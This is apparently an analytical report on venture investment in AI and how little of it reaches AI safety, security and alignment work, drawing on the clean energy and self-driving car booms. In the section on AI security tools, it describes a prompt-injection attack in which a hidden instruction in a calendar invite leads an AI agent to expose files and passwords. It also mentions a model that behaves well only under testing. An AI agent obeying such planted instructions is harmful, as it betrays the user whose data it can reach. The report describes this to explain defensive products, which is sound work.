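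The clean energy boom suggests that investor enthusiasm for AI safety may not be enough to sustain its funding. Investors rushed into clean energy, which had large public benefits, but left within a few years because too few customers were paying for those benefits. Clean energy's share of US venture rounds fell from more than 8% in 2008 to about 3% between 2016 and 2020. The boom still left some successful companies. Tesla raised its first venture round in 2004, slightly before the main rush, and its early investors had made about 26 times their money by the day it listed in 2010.

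### Self-driving cars

Safety was a side benefit in most earlier booms. Self-driving car companies have to achieve it above all, because people won't ride in a taxi that crashes too often. If investors neglected safety only because customers don't pay for it, we would expect them to have taken it seriously with self-driving cars.

Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009 and had few rivals for several years. The rush began around 2016, when General Motors bought Cruise, a three-year-old startup, and Uber bought Otto, a driverless truck company less than a year old. In early 2017, Ford promised $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a startup only a few months old. The largest investments came from carmakers, technology companies and the Vision Fund, a very large fund set up by the Japanese company SoftBank. Ordinary venture funds also invested, but their ten-year deadlines can explain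 only some of the rush.

Investors in self-driving cars faced an extreme version of the problem of slow evidence. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To be 95% confident that its cars are safer than that, a company would have to drive them about 230 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than ten years to cover that distance. Until then, outsiders had to judge companies by demonstrations, launch dates and how many miles their cars drove between takeovers by a test driver. A company could improve the mileage figure by testing on easier roads.

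#### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major crashes, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it restarted its prediction of her path each time the classification changed. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crosswalk.

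With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms, and had turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to step in, but she had been watching a television show on her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its self-driving unit had no safety division.

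The safety board mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's weak procedures for managing risk. Fixing these failures did not require a scientific advance. A second person in the car, a camera checking the driver's attention or a manager responsible for safety would have cost very little compared with what the company was spending on development.

A widely reported death in an accident for which Uber was responsible neither ended the rush into self-driving cars nor redirected it toward safety. About ten weeks later, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million paid at once and the rest when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. In April 2019, Uber's self-driving unit raised $1 billion from Toyota, the parts maker Denso and the Vision Fund, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. The accident evidently didn't make investors avoid Uber, though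 they may have had good private evidence that the company had improved, and its rivals may always have been more careful.

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who founded the driverless truck startup Starsky Robotics, wrote when it closed in 2020 that its heavy investment in safety had meant little to investors. From 2017, Starsky had spent much of its time on safety engineering, which added few features that investors could see. In June 2019, this work allowed it to run a truck on a public highway in Florida with nobody inside, but the company was winding down within months. Seltz-Axmacher was explaining his own company's failure, and he also blamed poor timing and investors' dislike of a business that operated trucks. But his account fits what one would expect when safety work produces little visible evidence for years.

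#### Argo, Cruise and Waymo

Argo had no comparable disaster. Ford and Volkswagen, its two main backers, closed it in October 2022, about two years after a deal that valued it at more than $7 billion. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its managers had concluded that a large, profitable robotaxi service was a long way off, and they preferred to spend the money on driver-assistance systems, which Ford could sell much sooner. A company could have made that choice without following other investors.

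Cruise went faster, and by August 2023 it had permission to run a paid robotaxi service throughout San Francisco at all hours. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company later admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

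The Vision Fund had already left by then. General Motors bought its stake in 2022 for $2.1 billion, more than twice the $900 million the fund had put in, and took over its commitment to invest the rest. An investor can therefore do very well from a company whose main product fails if a buyer appears early enough, and so has little reason to care how safe the product will be five years later.

Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after the work began. In February 2026, it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, remained the majority owner. By then, its cars had driven more than 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because serious injuries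 are much more common than deaths, Waymo could show this reduction long before it could prove that its cars killed fewer people.

The market eventually valued a safer product very highly. Waymo's owner spent billions of dollars while it waited for the evidence, and a fund that opened in 2009 would normally have closed before the big round. But Waymo is only one company, and it started earlier than its rivals and had more money. Argo might have done as well with an equally patient owner.

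The boom also supported some companies that sold safety technology to other companies. Applied Intuition, which makes software for testing self-driving systems in simulation, raised money in 2025 at a valuation of $15 billion. Intel bought Mobileye, whose cameras and chips help ordinary cars avoid collisions, for about $15 billion in 2017. Both had customers who could use their products immediately, whether or not robotaxis became profitable.

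### How much of this applies to AI?

Of the lessons from earlier booms, the need for a paying customer probably applies most directly to AI. Over the past forty years, venture money has gone mostly to computing and communications and to biotechnology. Janeway and colleagues note that the US government created much of the early demand in both areas. The Defense Department and NASA bought semiconductors while they were still expensive and unreliable, and public health insurance pays for new drugs. Clean energy startups had tax credits and loans but never got the carbon price their investors had hoped for. AI security and reliability tools already have paying customers, as Applied Intuition's software does, while alignment research is closer to clean electricity.

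The self-driving case suggests that patient owners matter when evidence takes years to gather. Some AI work needs the same patience, but much of it doesn't. An AI developer can test a coding agent on thousands of tasks in a day, sell it the next week and correct its mistakes with an update. Reliability may therefore improve faster in software than it did in self-driving cars. That speed also means a dangerous flaw could reach millions of users before anyone notices it, whereas Cruise had only a few hundred robotaxis.

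AI companies are also earning much more from customers than self-driving or clean energy startups did at a similar stage. This makes a total collapse less likely and gives developers money to spend on safety whatever venture investors think. But AI makes up a far larger share of venture investment than clean energy ever did. If the boom ended suddenly, investors would have few other successes to offset their losses, and the recession evidence suggests they would cut back first on young, research-heavy companies.

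Accidents may change investors' behavior less than one would hope. After the death in Tempe, investors kept funding the companies involved and their competitors. Cruise's crash had a much larger effect, partly because California could take away its permits and did so within about three weeks. American companies generally need no such permit to release an AI agent, so after a serious failure, investors might have no financial reason to care until the company lost customers or was sued.

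## Where did AI venture money go in 2025 and 2026?

US startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier full year. AI companies raised $355.9 billion of that, or 86%, according to Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026) in *Venture Monitor*, a quarterly report from PitchBook and NVCA. The table splits their figures between AI companies and all other startups.

| | AI companies | All other startups | AI's share |
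|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $121.2 billion | $237.4 billion | 34% |
| 2022 | $84.1 billion | $152.5 billion | 36% |
| 2023 | $70.6 billion | $95.6 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $115.8 billion | $99.4 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $209.0 billion | $110.2 billion | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | $355.9 billion | $56.8 billion | 86% |

Funding for startups outside AI has not fallen as the AI boom has grown. These startups have raised roughly $100 billion a year since 2023, and at the pace of the first half of 2026 they would raise about $114 billion that year. This fits Rhodes-Kropf's view that a boom adds to what investors would have funded anyway. But non-AI startups raised more than twice as much in 2021, and nobody knows how much they would be raising now without the AI boom.

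The pace of AI dealmaking has hardly changed. There were 6,827 deals in 2025 and 3,258 in the first half of 2026, about 43% of all US deals in both periods. But the average AI deal grew from $31 million to $109 million. Megadeals, which are rounds of $100 million or more, made up 87.5% of all the money in the first half of 2026. Smaller deals have held fairly steady, at about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, so almost all the recent growth has come from megadeals.

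### The four largest fundraisers

Four companies account for most of that growth. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo $16 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter.

These sizes are consistent with PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), which put the five largest first-quarter deals at $195.6 billion. The four first-quarter rounds add up to $188.6 billion, which leaves a plausible $7.0 billion for the fifth company, Databricks, whose software stores and analyzes business data.

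The four companies raised $253.6 billion in the half-year. Without them, AI companies raised $102.3 billion of the remaining $159.1 billion, or 64%, and excluding Databricks' $7.0 billion as well lowers the share to 63%. The four companies therefore explain why AI's share jumped to 86%, but AI companies raised most of the money even without them. The rest of the AI industry also raised money as fast as the whole AI industry had in 2025, when the total included a $40 billion round for OpenAI.

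The third quarter provides a check, because it had no round on the scale of the largest earlier ones. By the end of September, US startups had raised $515.8 billion in 2026, of which AI companies had raised 82.7%, as Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reported from PitchBook-NVCA data. Subtracting the first half leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, of which AI companies raised about $71 billion, or 69%. (This is approximate, since PitchBook revises its earlier figures.)

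### Why the databases disagree

Estimates of total venture investment in the same period can differ by tens of billions of dollars. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) put worldwide venture investment in the first half of 2026 at $560.3 billion, while the data company Crunchbase counted $510 billion (Riley, 2026).

For the third quarter, International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives figures from Crunchbase, and Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives figures from a rival, CB Insights.

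| Worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | All venture investment | AI companies | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $159 billion | $102 billion | 64% |
| KPMG | $170.9 billion | no figure | |
| CB Insights | $187.2 billion | $103.3 billion | 55% |

Crunchbase and CB Insights give almost the same figure for how much AI companies raised. They differ on AI's share of all venture investment because CB Insights counts $28 billion more in total.

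#### What counts as AI

Estimates of AI's share of venture investment can vary widely with the definition of an AI company. For 2025, the bank MUFG (2026) used PitchBook data to put AI's share of the worldwide total at 53%, while Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put it at just over a quarter. PitchBook's worldwide total was $512 billion, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), so the two shares differ by more than $100 billion.

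PitchBook seems to define AI broadly. Stanford and colleagues list fifteen of the most valuable private US startups with their PitchBook labels, and thirteen are labeled "AI & machine learning". Those thirteen include Stripe, which processes payments; Notion, which makes note-taking software; and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. PitchBook probably uses these labels to calculate its AI total, in which case a funding round for a payments company counts as money for AI.

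A broad definition of AI companies also inflates the trend. As ordinary software companies add AI features, they move into the AI column of the first table, and AI's share rises even if investors are backing the same kinds of company as before. This makes the steady total for other startups more surprising, because that group is probably shrinking.

#### What counts as venture capital

CB Insights' list of the largest European startup deals in the third quarter includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool FC, a football club founded in 1892. Venture totals also depend on whether a database counts loans. Stanford and colleagues count them separately. US startups borrowed $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including $20 billion that SpaceX used to refinance older debt.

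Even the number of deals is uncertain. CB Insights found that worldwide deals fell by 18% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and that AI deals fell by 21%. Stanford and colleagues estimate that US startups completed 9,646 deals in the first half, which would put 2026 about 18% ahead of 2025. Their estimate includes an allowance for deals that are not yet public. Small early rounds often take months to become public, so a count without such an allowance understates recent activity.

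#### What counts as new money

Investors had already promised $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before it was announced, according to Stanford and colleagues, so the headline figure overstated the new money. They add that many of the largest rounds combine old promises with new ones or are paid in installments. A database that records both the original promise and the closed round will count the same money twice.

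How a data provider dates a funding round can also move billions of dollars from one quarter to another. CB Insights reports that OpenAI raised the most in the third quarter, with $10 billion. Crunchbase reports that Databricks and Safe Superintelligence raised the most, with $5 billion each, perhaps because it assigned OpenAI's money to an earlier round.

Comparisons between years are therefore safest within one database. AI investment rose steeply in every database here, whatever the definition. By Bain's narrower count, AI's share of worldwide venture investment rose from 7% in 2023 to 15% in 2024 and more than 25% in 2025.

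### What the AI companies build

PitchBook divides AI companies into four groups. Horizontal platforms are general-purpose systems that many industries can use. They include frontier models, the most capable models available. Vertical applications serve a particular industry. The other two groups are semiconductors and autonomous machines, such as robots and self-driving cars. The table gives Crowdfund Insider's figures for the first quarter of 2026, and the last column leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo.

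| What the companies build | Number of deals | Money raised | Without the four largest fundraisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal platforms, including frontier models | 396 | $197 billion | $24 billion |
| Vertical applications | 948 | $22 billion | $22 billion |
| Autonomous machines | 118 | $29 billion | $13 billion |
| Chips | 84 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Frontier models dominated the quarter only because three companies raised so much. The other 393 deals for horizontal platforms together raised little more than the applications did. None of the four categories is for safety or reliability, so a startup that tests AI agents is counted under platforms or applications.

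PitchBook has no separate total for coding agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Stanford and colleagues list its valuation at $26 billion. It then raised more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Even a separate total would be incomplete, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents and pay for them from their general funds.

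Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) reports the Chinese venture firm Jinqiu's study of third-quarter deals by 25 venture firms. The 413 rounds in the sample totaled about $54 billion, including contributions from every investor in each round.

- **Computing and infrastructure** raised the most, at $10.8 billion, or 20% of the total.
- **AI applications for businesses** had the most rounds, 73, and raised $5.2 billion. Cognition, the legal software company Harvey, and Lovable, which lets people build software by describing it, raised $2.95 billion of that. The other 70 rounds averaged about $32 million.
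- **AI models** raised $4.9 billion in only seven rounds.

Models made up a much smaller share of this sample than of PitchBook's first-quarter data. The sample leaves out rounds that none of the 25 firms joined, but Crunchbase's figures also suggest that investors had moved toward physical equipment. The robotics, data center, semiconductor, energy and aerospace sectors each raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter. AI labs and data center companies were the most common among the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more, which included the data center builder Crusoe at $3.9 billion.

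Venture totals probably understate how much money data centers receive, because their builders also borrow heavily. Nscale, a British data center company, sold $3.36 billion of convertible bonds, which are loans that lenders can later exchange for shares. CoreWeave, which is publicly traded, sold another $3.7 billion.

### Prices and second rounds

Investors pay more for AI companies than for others at every stage. Startups usually name their funding rounds by letter, starting with Series A after a "seed" round. The table gives Stanford and colleagues' median valuations for the first half of 2026, not counting the new money.

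| Round | AI companies | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83 million | $44 million | 1.9 |
| Series B | $267 million | $134 million | 2.0 |
| Series C | $648 million | $398 million | 1.6 |
| Series D and later | $4,250 million | $644 million | 6.6 |

The gap at the latest stage has grown quickly. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) put the ratio at about three. Part of the gap may exist because AI companies at Series D have far more sales than typical software companies at the same stage. Medians for late rounds are also based on few deals.

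AI companies' valuations also rise faster between rounds. The median was 2.2 times the previous round's valuation, compared with 1.6 times for other companies. (Fortune (2026) gave 6.6 as the rise between rounds for late-stage AI companies, but that is almost certainly the ratio in the last row of the table.) Anthropic's valuation before new money rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months.

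Suppose a fund buys $10 million of shares in each of two startups, one in AI and one not, and each goes through two price rises typical for its sector. The AI shares are then worth $48 million on paper and the non-AI shares $26 million. A manager who doubts that AI companies are worth these prices may still want to own some before asking limited partners to invest in a new fund.

The gains may not last until an exit. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras opened at $385, more than twice the IPO price, but fell below the IPO price within weeks. Companies that last raised money in 2021, the previous hot market, now sell at a 59.1% discount to their valuation then, according to Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. The typical price rise also excludes every company that could not raise another round.

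Of the AI startups that raised their first venture money in 2025, 12.1% had raised a second round by mid-2026, compared with 6.9% of other startups. Both figures will grow, since most startups take longer than this to raise a second round. Financing risk, the risk that a startup can't raise its next round, is therefore lower in AI, which gives early investors a reason to prefer an AI startup over an equally good one in another field. But if AI startups are doing better, their investors would come back more often even if they ignored what other investors were doing.

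### Copying, progress or a few rich companies?

Much of the concentration comes from a few cash-rich corporations. Corporate venture investors took part in only 21.1% of US deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, but those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money. For AI alone, their deals accounted for 87.9% of the money, according to a PitchBook note that Huxiu cites. These figures count the whole round even if the corporation supplied only a little of it, so they overstate how much corporations invested.

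Venture funds' own fundraising gives a second estimate. From 2022 to the middle of 2026, US venture funds raised about $596 billion from their limited partners, while US startups raised about $1,350 billion. Even if the funds had charged no fees and invested every dollar in US startups, they could have supplied only 44% of the money the startups raised. Foreign funds and money left over from 2021 would raise that share somewhat, but much of the money must have come from other sources.

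Huxiu reports that the chipmaker Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026. In Anthropic's $65 billion round, Google led a $10 billion portion and Amazon a $5 billion portion. The combined $15 billion equals the amount that investors had promised earlier. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and Google and Amazon rent computers to them, so each can gain from a developer's growth even if the developer's shares do badly. These companies may be investing partly to keep a rival from winning the developer as a customer. That would be competition rather than herding, because it doesn't require anyone to think the rival knows more.

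Corporate money can't explain everything, since AI companies still received 64% of the investment when the four largest fundraisers are excluded. Customer demand is one likely reason. In September 2026, 55.9% of US businesses in an index kept by Ramp, a company card provider, were paying for AI, although the amount each one spent was no longer growing quickly. Businesses that use Ramp may adopt new software sooner than most, but figures like these could easily produce common-cause clustering, in which investors make similar bets because they respond to the same evidence.

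Some investors also have information that others lack. The trading firm Jane Street invested in the AI chip startup Etched in July 2026. By August it had tested the chips and begun to install them. It then led Etched's next round, so anyone who joined that round was following an investor that had used the product.

The number of deals for vertical applications fell in the first quarter to its lowest since 2018, though the amount invested remained close to its early 2022 peak. This decline is harder to interpret because it suggests that investors aren't backing every company with an AI label, but it is also consistent with late-stage investors agreeing on a few favorites and early investors no longer funding their competitors, as Bernstein and others found in industries with a lot of late-stage money.

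The best evidence of copying in this period comes from investors. Stanford and colleagues include an interview with the managers of two small venture firms. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures said that limited partners were chasing areas that already attracted money because they expected the largest returns there. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures in effect described financing risk when he said that strong, growing companies outside the current fashion "end up looking like zombies in venture portfolios". Both managers attract money by promising to be different from large firms, so they have an interest in portraying the rest of the industry as herding.

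Some of the largest rounds also went to young companies. Crunchbase found that half of the money in the third quarter went to companies started since 2022, and five of the eight companies that raised at least $3 billion were no more than four years old. Safe Superintelligence, which raised $5 billion, was founded in 2024. Investors in such companies have few results to judge, and the cascade model predicts the most copying in that situation. They do know who the founders are, however, and Safe Superintelligence's include Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. In the AngelList experiment, founders' backgrounds were the only factor that clearly attracted investors.

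AI's share of venture investment may fall soon because the ownership of some large AI companies is changing. SpaceX has bought xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to list on the stock market. Once OpenAI and Anthropic list, the money they raise will no longer count as venture capital, so a share near the 64% or 69% calculated above would not mean that investors had lost interest in AI.

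## How much money reaches AI safety and reliability tools?

PitchBook has no category for AI safety, so any total has to be added up from individual deals. Counted this way, startups selling AI security and reliability tools raised at least $844 million in 2025, equal to about 0.4% of what US AI companies raised. Charities gave roughly $550 million that year for alignment research, AI policy and related work. The amount that large AI developers spent themselves is unknown.

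The startup figure begins with New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, which lists 33 rounds worth $817 million between January 2025 and March 2026. New Market Pitch sells market research, and its list omits several large rounds that the companies announced themselves. The table adds six of these: LMArena ($100 million), Irregular ($80 million), Arize ($70 million) and Goodfire ($50 million) in 2025, and Goodfire ($150 million) and Braintrust ($80 million) in early 2026. Software for documenting compliance with AI rules counts as a reliability tool here, though it could be classified differently.

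| | 2025 | 2026 | Who pays | Largest sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security tools | $559 million in 22 rounds | $93 million in 3 rounds (first quarter) | Security departments of large companies | Noma Security and Airia, $100 million each |
| Reliability tools | $285 million in 10 rounds | $410 million in 4 rounds (first quarter) | Companies building AI products, and AI developers | LMArena and Goodfire, $150 million each |
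| Alignment research | About $550 million in grants | About $1.8 billion in grants, if funders keep to their plans (full year) | Charities, governments and AI developers | Coefficient Giving, about $400 million in 2025 |

Airia's $100 million came from its own co-founder, so it doesn't show what venture investors want. Without it, the 2025 total for security tools falls to $459 million.

### AI security tools

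An AI agent often works with an employee's permissions, which gives attackers a new way in. Kunal Anand, chief product officer of the network security company F5, describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a calendar invite. The agent reads the invite, follows the instruction and exposes files and passwords. An ordinary firewall may not detect the attack because the agent had permission for every step (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). AI security companies sell software that learns what each agent is supposed to do and blocks everything else.

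Investors have moved into this field quickly. More than a third of US cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026 went to AI security startups, most of which were working on agents, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*. The figures come from DataTribe, an investment firm that backs young security companies. Cybersecurity seed deals as a whole fell slightly for the second quarter in a row, while seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years. So AI security was taking a large share of a field that wasn't growing. (DataTribe allows that the decline may be ordinary variation.)

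Investors appear to be herding into safety-related work, which would contradict the idea that herds always prefer capabilities. But they may instead be responding independently to the same information, since every security investor could see companies giving agents access to their systems. Either way, demand for agent security depends on the spread of agents, so the rush into AI security probably results from the rush into deployment.

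The sums are also small. If there were 20 of these seed deals averaging $5 million, they would total $100 million, or about 0.14% of the roughly $71 billion that US AI companies raised in the same quarter.

Many of these startups may struggle to raise a Series A. DataTribe says a startup used to need about $1 million in yearly subscription revenue before its Series A, and a strong candidate now has closer to $3 million. The number of Series A deals has been roughly flat since early 2025, while the number of seed-funded startups has grown. If investors have crowded into agent security, some sound companies will fail because there are too few Series A deals for all of them.

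"AI-native" companies accounted for 50.5% of cybersecurity venture deals worldwide in 2025, according to PitchBook's *AI propels next phase of cybersecurity investment* (2025). Most of those companies use AI to protect ordinary computers and networks, which is useful but doesn't make AI systems safer.

### Reliability tools

The largest reliability deals went to companies that test AI models or explain how they work. LMArena runs a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly triple its valuation the previous May, according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*.

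LMArena probably does not belong in a safety total, though its two rounds make up $250 million of the $695 million in the reliability row. Its votes measure which answers people prefer, and such scores largely track general capability, as the MT-Bench results showed. AI developers also use high LMArena rankings to advertise new models. An investor with no interest in safety could have had good reasons to join either round.

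Braintrust has a more conventional business, in which the customer who pays gets the benefit. Software developers use it to score their AI products on test cases before and after release. Fiddler, which raised $30 million in early 2026, monitors AI agents as they run. It traces their decisions, flags invented answers and keeps records for auditors.

Goodfire is the closest of these companies to alignment research. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The results could help developers catch a model that behaves well only during testing, but few customers have needed such a product so far. Investors still put $150 million into the company in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

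The 2025 reliability total would be 44% higher if it included the $125 million that LangChain raised in October. LangChain sells both LangSmith and software for building AI applications, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the money went to each.

### Alignment research

Alignment research depends mostly on donors, governments and the budgets of AI developers.

Eight charitable funders gave about $554 million to AI safety in 2025, judging by their published grants and announcements. About $400 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The total is rough. It includes grants for AI policy work and for training new researchers, and it may count some money twice because the funders also give to one another.

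One charity, Coefficient Giving, supplies 72% of the money, which gives it far more influence over alignment research than any venture firm has over AI startups. A single funder can't herd, but a mistake in its strategy could leave a good idea unfunded, just as herding among investors could. Smaller funders offer some protection. Manifund, where individual grant-makers decide independently, made 234 grants in 2025 averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving's 226 grants averaged about $1.8 million.

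Donors expect to give much more in 2026, perhaps $1.8 billion in total. Coefficient Giving may give about $1 billion. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, could add about $250 million. A collapse in AI valuations would therefore reduce the money for alignment research as well as for startups.

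Public funding is harder to add up. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, puts government programs at about $160 million, apparently by adding $100 million for the British AI safety institute, $50 million for the Canadian one and $10 million for the American one. But Canada's $50 million is in Canadian dollars and covers five years, and Britain's £100 million was a starting fund in 2023, so the yearly figure could be much lower. Only part of the money pays for alignment research, though Britain's institute launched a £15 million program for that research in 2025.

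Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities support the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which gives money to outside researchers. The fund started in 2023 with a little over $10 million.

Venture investors also have a small role here. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup program Y Combinator, runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which invests $100,000 at a time, according to Maginative's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. The fund is open to companies working on alignment. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston concedes that some of the most serious dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival, are unlikely to have profit-driven solutions and need public money. The concession carries some weight because he invests in AI safety startups and has reason to claim otherwise.

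### Is Anthropic a safety company?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly out of concern about safety, and it does a great deal of alignment research. It raised $95.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Safety's share of US AI venture investment in those six months would be about 27% if all of that money counted as safety funding, and below 1% if none of it did.

Only part of Anthropic's $95.6 billion should count as safety funding, because most of it pays for computers to train and run models that compete directly with OpenAI's and Google's. If Anthropic spent 1% of the total on alignment research, that would be $956 million, more than all the charities gave in 2025.

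Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify. It raised $2 billion in 2025 and $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it says it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. If the company succeeds, the same research will have produced both the capability and the safety, so the cost could not be divided between them. The two rounds total more than five times what all the security and reliability startups in the table raised in fifteen months.

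Investors in both companies presumably expect to profit from powerful AI. Their investment is therefore weak evidence that venture capitalists value safety, even if some of the money pays for safety research.

### Safety's share of the boom

The next table compares the security and reliability startups with US AI companies as a whole. It leaves out Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The four largest fundraisers are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo.

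| | All AI companies | Security and reliability startups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised in 2025 | $209.0 billion | $844 million | 0.40% |
| Deals in 2025 | 6,827 | 32 | 0.47% |
| Money raised in the first quarter of 2026 | $253 billion | $503 million | 0.20% |
| The same, without the four largest fundraisers | $64 billion | $503 million | 0.79% |
| Deals in the first quarter of 2026 | 1,546 | 7 | 0.45% |

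Safety's share of the money depends heavily on whether the four largest fundraisers are counted, but its share of deals stayed at just under 0.5%. So safety startups are few, as well as small compared with OpenAI. If investors only preferred to make bigger bets on capabilities, we would expect safety to have a larger share of deals.

These shares are too low because the list is missing some deals. DataTribe's proportion would imply more than ten AI security seed deals in a quarter with only 30 cybersecurity seed deals, but the table has three security rounds of any size for the first quarter of 2026. The list also includes some foreign companies, which raises the shares. Even if three-quarters of the money were missing, the 2025 share would be only 1.6%.

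The low share means that the rush into agent security, however dramatic it looks to security investors, is a very small part of the AI boom. It doesn't prove a shortage, because testing an AI product should cost much less than building one, and nobody knows what the right share would be.

### The ratio of 1 to 250

People concerned about AI safety often say that AI capabilities receive about 250 times as much money as safety, but they often don't show the calculation. The startup figures for 2025 give almost the same ratio, since $209.0 billion divided by $844 million is 248. The match is partly luck, because including LangChain's $125 million lowers the ratio to 216, and other people reach very different answers.

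| Estimate | Money for AI development | Money for safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI startups against safety startups and charities, 2025 | $209 billion | $1.4 billion | 150 |
| US AI startups against safety startups, 2025 | $209 billion | $844 million | 248 |
| *About me and Manifund*, 2025 | $100 billion to $500 billion | $100 million to $500 million | 1,000 |
| AI Safety Research Fund, 2025 | $360 billion | $110 million to $130 million | 2,800 |

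*About me and Manifund*, a note about the charitable funder of that name, gets its ratio of 1,000 by matching the low ends of its two ranges and the high ends. The same ranges allow anything from 200 to 5,000. The AI Safety Research Fund, a nonprofit that gives grants and wants more donors, uses the top of its range for safety spending to reach 2,800. Its safety figure looks out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone gave more than three times as much in 2025. It may come from estimates like the one in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on a forum for charitable donors, which put worldwide safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.)

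Estimates of safety spending often start from grant records, which don't include what AI developers pay their own safety staff. The companies don't publish these budgets. If the developers employed 500 people on safety and spent $1 million a year on each, including their computing, that would add $500 million and lower the ratio in the first row from 150 to 110. Public promises aren't a reliable guide to spending. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but later press reports said the team received far less. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

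The figure for spending on AI development is just as doubtful. Much of that money buys chips and data centers, which alignment researchers need less of. If 80% of capability money and 20% of safety money went on hardware, an overall ratio of 250 would fall to about 63 for the remaining spending, which goes mostly to people. A reader of Apart's post pointed out that spending on AI development also includes a good deal of work on reliability and security.

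Ratios also can't show how much safety work would be enough. The forum post describes an analysis by the economist Charles Jones, which implies that the United States should spend $300 billion to $1.5 trillion on AI safety, or 3,000 to 15,000 times what the world spent in 2024. One reader objected that the post left out how much risk each dollar would remove. The argument depends on that number, which nobody has a good way to measure.

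Donations may not grow much relative to the money AI companies raise. Charities may give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, but US AI companies raised 1.7 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. In 2025, charities gave $1 for every $377 that AI companies raised. If half of the $1.8 billion in donations planned for 2026 arrived in the first half of the year, charities gave $1 for every $400 raised in that period.

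### Large companies are buying the startups

Larger companies have bought, or agreed to buy, at least five of the 33 startups on New Market Pitch's list. Zscaler bought SplxAI in late 2025, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo. Fortinet acquired Virtue AI, according to *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* (Kerravala, 2026). In November, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode and Fiddler.

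The table shows five purchases with known prices from the second half of the year or just before it. The last column gives the amount a venture fund would receive if it owned 15% of the startup at the sale.

| Startup | Buyer | Announced in 2026 | Price | Value of a 15% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entro | SailPoint | June | $200 million (reported) | $30 million |
| Oasis Security | Cyera | July | $1 billion | $150 million |
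| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | November | $400 million (reported) | $60 million |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November | $95 million (reported) | $14 million |
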